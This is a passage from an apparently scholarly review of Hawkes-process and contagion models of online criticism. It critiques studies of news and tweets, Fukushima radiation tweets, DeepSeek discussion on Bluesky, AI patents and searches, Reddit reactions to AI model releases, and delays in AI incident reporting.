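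In their summary, Lindström and colleagues describe a causal relation between tweets and news reports, but Granger's definition of causality concerns only prediction. The most obvious common cause is the protests. Someone in the crowd can post a video within a minute, while a reporter needs an hour to file a story, so the tweets would help predict the reports even if no journalist looked at Twitter. More than half of the most-shared tweets in the collection contained original pictures or videos, often from the protests.

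A platform missing from the model could also be the common cause. The video of Floyd's arrest first spread on Facebook, which neither stream includes. Lindström and colleagues checked their test on 100 simulated data sets in which the two streams had no influence on each other, and it wrongly found influence in only one. But the simulated streams also shared no outside cause, so the check does not measure how often a common cause would make the test wrongly find influence. Adding the times of the protests as an input, or studying hours when Twitter was unavailable, would address the possibility of a common cause more directly.

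### News coverage as an intervention

Calderon, Ram and Rizoiu treat news as something that a government or publisher could change. Their *Opinion Market Model* treats opinions as brands that compete for a limited amount of attention. It has two tiers. The lower tier is a multivariate Hawkes model of the total number of posts on each platform, with public interest as an outside input. The upper tier divides the total among opinions, and the share of opinion i on a platform is

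sᵢ = e^(Tᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(Tⱼ).

Tᵢ is a score that adds up the effects of news coverage and of the other opinions. These effects can be negative because the exponential keeps every share positive. The model can therefore represent a news report that reduces the share of critical posts, which the basic Hawkes process cannot.

Calderon and colleagues applied the model to 74,461 tweets and 7,974 Facebook posts and comments about the Australian bushfires of 2019–2020. The posts expressed or rejected six opinions, for example that arsonists had caused the fires or that climate change was a hoax. The researchers used Google searches to measure public interest. The news input was the daily number of articles on each opinion from reputable Australian outlets and from controversial international ones, adjusted for public interest. They fitted the model to the first 75 days and predicted the last 15.

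Including news coverage improved the model's predictions of each opinion's share of posts. The distance between predicted and actual shares, where 0 is a perfect prediction, fell from 1.5 to 1.1 on Facebook and from 0.33 to 0.26 on Twitter, where an older competing model also scored 0.26. The error for the total number of posts was also slightly smaller with news (27.98%) than without it (28.18%), which Calderon and colleagues interpret as a sign that media coverage shapes attention. But news in their model affects only how the total is divided among opinions, so this difference is presumably random variation between simulations.

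They then changed the amount of news on one opinion at a time, by up to 100% in either direction, and simulated the last 15 days 50 times. More coverage by reputable outlets generally reduced the share of far-right opinions on both platforms. On Twitter, however, more reputable coverage of the claims that arsonists had caused the fires, or that the fires had nothing to do with climate change, increased the far-right share. Calderon and colleagues suggest that such coverage draws attention to the claims. They selected the articles by keyword, so a report that rebuts a claim counts the same as one that repeats it, and the model cannot be used to test whether the tone of coverage matters.

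In the fitted model, Twitter posts for and against the same claim increased each other's share, probably because the two sides were arguing. Calderon and colleagues suggest that promoting a different point, such as the evidence for climate change, would reduce the arson claim's share more than contradicting it directly would. If the same is true of controversies about technologies, a company that answers every accusation could keep those accusations in circulation.

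These results depend on many parameters. With 12 positions on two platforms, the model has 576 possible effects between opinions and another 288 from news, while the Facebook data contain fewer than 8,000 posts. In a second test, on the popularity of ten music artists, Calderon and colleagues point out that some estimated rivalries match real feuds, such as the inhibition estimated between Taylor Swift and Justin Bieber. A few matches are weak support, because ten artists form 45 pairs and a reader could find a story in celebrity news to fit many of them.

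Calderon and colleagues state that the model does not prove media coverage changes anyone's opinion. They recommend using it to choose which interventions to test in a controlled experiment, such as increasing reputable coverage of one claim and reducing it for another. With observational data, it is unclear whether coverage affects a claim's spread, since editors may cover a claim more because it is already spreading. An experiment that varied coverage at random would rule out that explanation, and its results could be compared with the model's predictions.

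## What has been measured for nuclear power and artificial intelligence

Published Hawkes estimates mostly describe retweets, chat messages, videos and general news. No study appears to have fitted the model to criticism of one particular technology. Paudel and colleagues came close, but they pooled claims about 5G with other Covid-19 rumours. *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions* (Tschofenig, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) fits a Hawkes process to the sharing of 15 conspiracy narratives, including ones about 5G and vaccines, but only to describe how people repeat a claim they have already endorsed.

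For nuclear power and AI, researchers have mostly counted posts and classified their sentiment. These data still help show how fast activity fell after a shock and whether people were responding to one another or to the news.

### Radiation tweets after Fukushima

The accident at the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear power plant in Japan began on 11 March 2011. Nishimoto, Ota and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating the Duration of Public Concern*, examined 18.9 million Japanese tweets that about 1.17 million accounts posted over the following year. The daily count peaked at 388,984 soon after the accident, fell until May and then held roughly steady. The median daily count was 43,345, about a ninth of the peak.

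These figures don't determine the shape of the decline. If the count first reached a ninth of its peak on day 60, an exponential curve with a half-life of 19 days would fit, and so would a power law with an exponent of 0.54. That exponent would be close to the 0.6 that Crane and Sornette associate with an outside shock that spreads widely. But when Nishimoto and colleagues compared the tweets with radiation readings from eight monitoring posts at the plant, the tweets and the readings fell in much the same way at some posts. People who reacted only to the day's readings, and never to one another, would have produced a similar decline in tweets.

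The tweet record begins on the day of the accident, so nobody can check whether the rate of tweets returned to its pre-accident average, as it would in a subcritical Hawkes process.

Two later spikes had clear outside causes. On 10 September the minister of economy, trade and industry made a negative remark about the accident, which the media broadcast. On 13 October people learned that a sealed radioactive source lay under a house in Tokyo. The source had nothing to do with the power plant, but users treated it as more news about radiation exposure. Perhaps the accident had made people quicker to respond to anything radioactive. A model with a fixed background rate and a fixed branching ratio, n, cannot represent such a change.

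Retweets made up 51% of the tweets. If every retweet counts as triggered and every other tweet as exogenous, a rough estimate of n is 0.51, and the average cascade has about two tweets. The true value could be higher, because people also write their own tweets in response to others, or lower, because many people who retweeted a news bulletin would have heard the news anyway. Automated accounts also complicate the estimate. The busiest 1% of accounts posted at least 243 tweets each and together at least 15% of the total, and many of these tweets were routine messages such as daily radiation reports.

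Nishimoto and colleagues also report a "mean attenuation period" of 31.9 days for the word "radioactive". This is the average time from the accident until an account first used the word, not the time public concern took to fade. An account that first used the word on day 2 and then repeated it every day for a year counts as two days. A quarter of the accounts never used it. If each of them had counted as a full year, the average would have been at least 90 days, so the figure also depends on how the method handles accounts that drop out of the data.

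Counting all tweets can also hide a change in sentiment. *Tweeting disaster*, by Li, Akin and colleagues, analysed English-language tweets about nuclear power before, during and after the accident, and found that they were mainly pessimistic in the weeks after it and later became more neutral and uncertain. If the total falls to a ninth while the critical share halves, critical tweets fall to an eighteenth, so a model fitted to all tweets would overestimate how long the criticism lasted.

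Li and colleagues suggest that the subject may have faded rapidly from traditional news while concern continued on Twitter, particularly in American states nearer to Japan. If so, news coverage had less influence on the later tweets, and conversation among users is a more likely explanation for them. Their wording is tentative, and testing the idea would require a daily count of news articles to compare with the daily count of tweets.

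### What the retweet simulation assumed

*Simulation of Information Spreading on Twitter Concerning Radiation* examines how critics came to dominate the discussion in 24.3 million tweets from March to September 2011. In an earlier analysis of the same tweets, 2% of accounts were the source of 80% of retweets. Some of these influential accounts gave scientific facts, some belonged to news organisations and journalists, and others wrote emotionally and criticised the government and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company. In March people mostly retweeted the scientists and the news media. By September the critics received 2.4 times as many retweets as the other two groups together.

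In the simulation, each account supports the critics, supports the scientists and news media, or is neutral. At the start, only the nine most retweeted accounts on each side have an opinion. At every step, each account adds up the opinions of the accounts it retweets, giving more weight to those it retweets often. It also counts its own current opinion, with a weight a between 0 and 1, and adopts whichever side has the larger total. After 50 steps the opinions stop changing. In simulations of 181 overlapping weeks, a = 0.31 came closest to the real balance between the two sides.

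The simulation treats a retweet as agreement. The researchers think this was reasonable for Japan in 2011, when Twitter was fairly new there, but less so now that people often share a post to argue with it. Each simulated week starts afresh and the steps have no length in minutes or hours, so the simulation gives neither a branching ratio nor a decay rate.

Its agreement with the real data is also weaker evidence than it looks. Each week's network consists of that week's actual retweets, so the input already contains the shift towards the critics. The researchers then chose *a* to match that shift as closely as possible.

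They also tried adding 10% more retweets for the leading accounts on one side. The critics' share fell most when new accounts retweeted the scientists and news media directly, and less when existing followers retweeted them more often. This result follows largely from the assumption that a person who retweets an account adopts its opinion.

A simpler explanation for the shift is that the two sides changed how much they posted. As the months passed, the influential critics posted more and the influential scientists and news accounts posted less, which would have moved the balance even if each tweet had drawn the same number of retweets throughout. The data include the source of every retweet, so counting retweets per tweet or fitting a Hawkes model with one stream for each side would show whether criticism had become more contagious.

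### A contagion model of an AI release

The closest equivalent for AI is *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026), which models how talk about DeepSeek R1 spread in 17 communities on Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model, on 20 January 2025. A week later, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's American App Store, and shares in AI companies fell sharply. Nvidia alone lost about $590 billion in value.

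Huynh and colleagues found the communities through "starter packs", lists of accounts that users recommend to one another, and recorded who followed whom. A user counts as active for 24 hours after posting anything that contains "deepseek". A user who has not yet joined in does so at the rate

β · (number of active accounts the user follows) + μ(t).

The first term is contagion, and μ(t) is the influence of news from outside. Users stop being active at a rate γ. These combine into a single number,

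R₀ = (β/γ) · λ,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the follower network and is higher when members are densely connected. R₀ plays much the same part as the branching ratio in a Hawkes model with a finite audience: below 1, talk that spreads only through the network dies out.

| Community | Members | Share who posted | Outside influence on 27 January, compared with normal | R₀ at the peak | Peak, days after 27 January began |
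|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI activists | 349 | 19.8% | 112 times | 1.81 | 2.9 |
| Computer science | 2,822 | 9.7% | 78 times | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| General AI topics | 1,322 | 21.1% | 52 times | 1.43 | 1.5 |
| AI research | 1,826 | 10.7% | 19 times | 1.37 | 1.6 |
| Anti-AI activists | 588 | 16.0% | 110 times | 1.08 | 1.4 |
| Economics | 3,302 | 5.1% | 342 times | 1.03 | 1.3 |
| Genetics and biotechnology | 2,460 | 2.0% | 76 times | 0.74 | 1.5 |

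Pro-AI and anti-AI activists reacted almost equally strongly to the news, but the model gives the pro-AI group a much higher R₀. Huynh and colleagues attribute about half of this gap to a more tightly connected network and half to faster spread along each connection. They conclude that a strong response to an event is distinct from strong contagion, and that counting posts alone would not distinguish the two.

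The separation depends heavily on how the model handles the news. The model raises the outside influence for only 24 hours, on 27 January, but activity peaked later than that in every community in the table. Newspapers kept writing about DeepSeek after those 24 hours, so the model probably counts some of the continuing reaction to the news as contagion. This would inflate R₀ most in the group that peaked last, the pro-AI activists.

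The choice of date matters too. Huynh and colleagues chose 27 January based on app rankings, share prices and press coverage. If they had used the release date, a week earlier, the model would have had no outside event to explain the surge and would have attributed nearly all of it to users influencing one another.

The estimate of outside influence comes from members who followed nobody active at the time, since they cannot have caught the subject from an account they follow in the group. But in a group where people follow 35 others on average, members with no active contacts are probably less involved in the subject than the rest. They would then respond less to the news, and the stronger response of other members would look like contagion.

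The samples are also small, with about 69 people posting in the pro-AI group and 94 in the anti-AI group. Any mention of DeepSeek counts, whether it praises or attacks the model, so the R₀ of 1.08 for anti-AI activists measures the spread of all their talk about DeepSeek, not just criticism.

Outside the case study, Huynh and colleagues counted weekly mentions of five families of AI models from January 2025 to August 2026. Most news, including the GPT-5 launch and a scandal over child sexual abuse material involving the chatbot Grok, produced a spike that soon faded. Mentions of Anthropic's Claude, however, rose in early 2026, before a backlash over its military use, and stayed high afterwards. The backlash added a spike on top of this rise. A Hawkes model with a constant background rate would tend to attribute the lasting rise to long cascades, but it might only mean that more people were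 using Claude.

### Patents, searches and the ChatGPT launch

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Coupled-NeuralHP*, fitted a self-exciting model to AI data, but the events are patents. They asked whether new AI technology and public interest affect each other, using US data from January 2014 to December 2023. The patent office's classifiers picked out AI inventions from 7.1 million patent documents and sorted them into eight fields, such as vision and speech. To measure public interest, Rafe and Das combined monthly Google searches for 20 terms, including "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and "AI regulation", into one index.

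In each field d, patents appear at the rate

λ_d(t) = softplus(μ_d + Σ α · ω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)) + γ_d · z).

The sum runs over earlier patents in all eight fields. Each pair of fields has its own α, the strength of the earlier patents' influence, and ω, the rate at which it fades. The variable z is the state of public interest that month, and γ_d is its effect on patents. Softplus is a smooth function that keeps the rate positive. A separate equation updates public interest each month from its previous value and the previous month's patents, through a set of links called B. The model does not represent public interest as individual events, so it has no branching ratio for the public.

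Rafe and Das trained the model on data from 2014 to 2021, used 2022 to choose between versions and tested the chosen version on 2023. The table shows the typical error for public interest, where lower is better, and a log-likelihood for patents, where values closer to zero are better.

| Model | Error for public interest | Score for patents |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen version | 0.295 | −30.4 |
| Without the links from patents to the public | 0.295 | −30.3 |
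| With links from the public to patents added | 0.295 | −36.5 |
| Without its separate formula for forecasting searches | 0.448 | −30.4 |
| Hawkes model of patents alone | – | −34.7 |
| Regression on past searches and patents | 0.295 | – |

Removing the links from patents to the public left the error for public interest unchanged. Adding links in the opposite direction made the patent forecasts clearly worse. The good forecasts of public interest came from the separate formula, which uses the current month's searches, recent patent counts and the time of year. Leaving the patent counts out of that formula raised the error only from 0.295 to 0.316, and the uncertainty range for the difference includes zero. The 4.3-point lead over the plain Hawkes model of patents is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from −9.2 to 14.0.

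Rafe and Das describe the links as sparse, one-way and stable, since four of the eight links from patents to the public remained active in every test. This pattern comes largely from the settings. Rafe and Das capped active links at half, the model reached that cap each time, and the version they chose had the links from the public to patents switched off. The choice of fields is better evidence, because language, speech and hardware kept their links in all five repeated runs.

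In 60 simulated data sets with known links, the method scored 0.73 (1 is perfect) at finding the links from patents to the public, while a standard regression scored 0.39. The method can therefore detect such links when they exist and the data follow its assumptions.

They also tested whether AI milestones changed the relationship. For each month of 2022, they compared one model of the surrounding two years with separate models for the year before and the year after. If the relationship changed that month, the separate models should fit better. Four months contained milestones, including ChatGPT's release in November, and the other eight served as a comparison. The separate models improved the fit most for February, which had no milestone, and November ranked 11th of 12.

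The ranking of 11th is weak evidence of how the public reacted to ChatGPT, and it doesn't show that the public hardly noticed. The score combines patents with searches, and the patent part varies far more from month to month. On the search part alone, the published figures put November fifth and December second, just behind January 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so December was the first full month of public reaction, though Rafe and Das counted it as a month without a milestone. The differences are tiny, so the search figures don't demonstrate a break either.

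Searches also measure attention rather than attitudes, as Rafe and Das point out. Someone who searches for "AI regulation" may want more of it or less. Rafe and Das compared their index with Pew Research Center surveys in which people said whether they had heard a lot about AI, and found a correlation of 0.57. The comparison used only three dates, and with three points even a correlation of 0.99 could arise by chance.

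### How Reddit reacted to new models

Reddit posts provide more direct evidence of criticism. Rahimzadeh and colleagues collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums between October 2022 and December 2025. For each new AI model, they compared posts about its maker in equal periods before and after the release. The table shows the change in the share of posts that were positive or negative, in percentage points.

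| Release | Positive posts | Negative posts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 | +8.0 |
| Claude 4.1 | −0.5 | +6.4 |
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 |

A burst of complaints can arise without existing users changing their minds. Posts that mentioned only DeepSeek rose from 119 before the release to 2,253 after it, and many of the new ones came from people who met errors and outages because too many others were trying the service. Everyone who hits the same outage has the same reason to complain. Even if no post had influenced any other, the mean and variance formula would give n ≈ 0.97 for those two periods.

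After GPT-5, complaints about removed features and lost trust fell around the time OpenAI released GPT-5.1, about three months later. Rahimzadeh and colleagues describe this as calming down rather than new enthusiasm. But complaints also fade on their own. If they halved every 30 days, the 60 days after any date would contain a quarter as many as the 60 days before it, even if nothing happened on that date. To credit GPT-5.1 with the recovery, an analyst would have to show that complaints fell faster than they were already falling.

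*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) shows the size of the burst more clearly. It analyses 137,154 posts from r/ChatGPT, the main ChatGPT forum, which averaged 125 posts a day. From 7 to 14 August 2025, after GPT-5 appeared, users wrote 4,898 posts, or between 600 and 700 a day. Of these, 1,332 (27%) expressed anger at a product version, objected to the removal of GPT-4o or complained of lost conversations. These complaints account for only about a third of the posts above the weekly average. Treating the whole burst as backlash would therefore overstate the backlash about threefold, although some of the remaining posts probably contained other kinds of criticism.

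At least 30% of those complaints involved emotional support from ChatGPT or attachment to it. Such posts had become steadily more common since OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so the group affected by the model's removal in August 2025 had been growing for over a year. The strength of the reaction may reflect the size of that group more than users' influence on one another.

Dai and colleagues found the turning point of May 2024 by fitting straight lines whose slope could change only on the dates of twelve OpenAI releases. If the real change had begun in April, when ChatGPT gained a memory feature, the method would still have had to place it on one of those dates. They accept that their design does not establish causes. A month-by-month comparison that includes months without milestones, like the one Rafe and Das made, would be useful here.

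For *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues gathered 931,640 posts from 15 forums opposed to AI, four that support it, two that debate it and four for general discussion. A language model labelled 30% of the posts in the opposing, supporting and debate forums as toxic, meaning rude enough to drive people away, compared with 4.4% in the general forums.

In March 2025 ChatGPT users began turning photographs into pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, and many artists objected. Posts in the polarised forums rose by 141%, but the toxic share stayed between 28% and 32% from February to April. If hostile posts had a higher branching ratio than civil ones, their share should have risen as the cascades grew in such a large burst. The stable share is therefore evidence against the idea that hostility feeds on itself more than ordinary argument does.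 The evidence is modest, because an influx of new and initially milder participants could have hidden such an effect.

Part of the 141% may also come from the opening of r/antiai, the largest anti-AI forum, which received its first post that same month and collected 47,035 posts in 15 months. A new forum can draw posts from people who previously had nowhere to put them, so its opening would look like a surge in anger even if opinions had not changed.

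The two sides seem to respond to each other. In the forums that support AI, 67% of toxic posts attacked people who oppose it. In the anti-AI forums, 47% attacked people who support it, although in some smaller ones the main targets were AI systems and companies. A Hawkes model with a stream for each side could test whether a burst on one side raises the rate on the other.

### What a Hawkes fit would need from Reddit

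None of these Reddit studies fits a contagion model, and the posts behind their figures would not be enough to fit one, because the counts of complaints, moods and toxic posts cover only posts that open a discussion. Zhang and colleagues also read the comments in 465 threads about anti-AI tools, but to learn who had released or deployed the tools, not how quickly people replied. Reddit records which comment each reply answers, and Koyama and Shinomoto used those records to check their estimate for coronavirus comments. The same check would be possible for the GPT-5 week.

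But contagion within a discussion is only part of a backlash. A critic who reads an angry thread and then starts another one leaves no recorded link between the two. To estimate n for new threads, the analyst would have to rely on timing alone and would need the times of the outside events: the release, each outage, each company announcement and each widely read article.

The filters would also have to be removed. Dai and colleagues dropped posts with fewer than two comments, which is a sensible way to exclude spam. But these posts have few or no children in the family tree, so the average number of responses is too high without them. Zhang and colleagues removed deleted posts and posts with little or no text, which left 39% of the original posts in the polarised forums. Missing posts lower the estimate of n from timing. By the mean and variance formula, if the true value were 0.8 and the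 39% were a random sample, the estimate would be about 0.69. Posts do not go missing at random, however, because moderators are more likely to delete hostile ones.

A fit would also have to account for time of day and growth. In *Modelling superspreading dynamics and circadian rhythms in online discussion boards*, a study of the forum r/ireland, items submitted between 4 a.m. and noon led to discussions of about 4 contributions on average, and those submitted between 3 p.m. and 2 a.m. to about 2.5. A company may therefore receive more replies if it announces an unpopular change in the morning than if it announces the same change in the evening. Growth is the larger problem over long periods. After cleaning, monthly posts in the polarised AI forums rose from 124 in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026, and a constant background rate cannot describe both months.

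In these studies, language models label which posts are critical, and their labels agree reasonably well with human judgement. But in a test sample, 27% of the posts that Zhang and colleagues' detector marked as toxic were not toxic according to people, and the detector missed 21% of the posts that people considered toxic. Such errors matter more for a Hawkes model than for an overall percentage, because they largely cancel out in a percentage, while each one adds or removes an event in a model of timing.

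### A coordinated day of protest

Street protests have fewer labelling problems, but their dates alone may not show whether one protest prompted another. Opposition to data centres, the large buildings that house the computers behind AI, is a good test case. Neighbouring towns may copy a dispute over a local site, but a national group can also ask people everywhere to protest on the same day.

Suppose that towns across the United States together hold an average of one such protest a day for six months, independently of one another, and that a national coordinator persuades 140 towns to protest on one Saturday in that period. No protest causes any other. The daily count has a mean of 1.8 and a variance of about 108, so the mean and variance formula gives n ≈ 0.87. This would imply that nearly nine in ten protests were responses to earlier ones.

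Using exact starting times would make the problem worse. If protests in every town begin at noon local time, those in the eastern states start three hours before those in the Pacific states. A model that includes location could then show protest spreading west when the delay only reflects the time zones.

Protest counts on the following days can help distinguish the two explanations. If 140 outside protests had happened in a process with n = 0.87, they should eventually lead to more than 900 further protests. If the coordinator's call explains that day's protests, the count should drop back on Sunday to about one a day. An analyst should therefore leave the coordinated day out of the fit, or enter it as an outside event, and see how much of n remains.

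Contagion may still have played a part if towns joined because they saw others join. That influence would have acted in the weeks before the protest, when groups were signing up, so the events to model would be the registration dates. A list that grew faster as it got longer would be consistent with contagion, but reminders from the coordinator as the day approached could produce the same curve.

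### When harm happens and when people hear of it

Criticism of a technology often follows accidents and misuse, so a Hawkes model should include them as outside events. Each should be dated to when the public found out, which may be long after the harm. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this delay in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of media reports about harm involving AI. The delay averaged 170 days for 75 incidents with self-driving vehicles between 2014 and 2025. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), the median delay after 2021 was one day.

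An average and a median are not directly comparable, and a few very late reports can raise an average a great deal. Still, the difference matters for a model. If a crash happens in January and newspapers reveal it in June, an analyst who enters the crash in January will find no response until a burst five months later with no apparent cause. The model would attribute that burst to people influencing one another. For deepfakes, an analyst could usually use either the date of the incident or the date of the first report.

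The number of reports per incident gives an upper limit on how much coverage of an incident prompts further coverage of it. The database has 565 reports for 75 self-driving incidents and 1,114 for 296 deepfake incidents. If the first report of each incident came from outside and all the others were responses to earlier reports, n would be 0.87 for self-driving vehicles and 0.73 for deepfakes. The real values are probably lower, since some newspapers would have covered an incident even if no rival had.

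Some reports clearly trigger others. Early in 2026 the AI Incident Database stated in a blog post that deepfake fraud had become a default business model. Four days later the Guardian described the finding as a study in an article. The link from the post to the article is known from their content, so such cases are valuable for checking a fitted model.

Media reports are also a poor measure of how much harm occurs. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with the incidents in the database from January 2019 to February 2025. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, or at most 0.20 after allowing for a delay of up to six months. The database had zero to four incidents a month, while the official records had up to 22 collisions.

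This is less of a problem for a model of backlash than for a model of safety, because people can react only to what they hear about. But an analyst cannot expect official accident figures, used as the outside input, to explain the criticism. A single crash that reaches the news may start a controversy, while a month with 20 collisions that don't may pass quietly. Which crashes reach the news may also depend on how critical the public already is, so even the dates of media reports may not be a purely outside influence.
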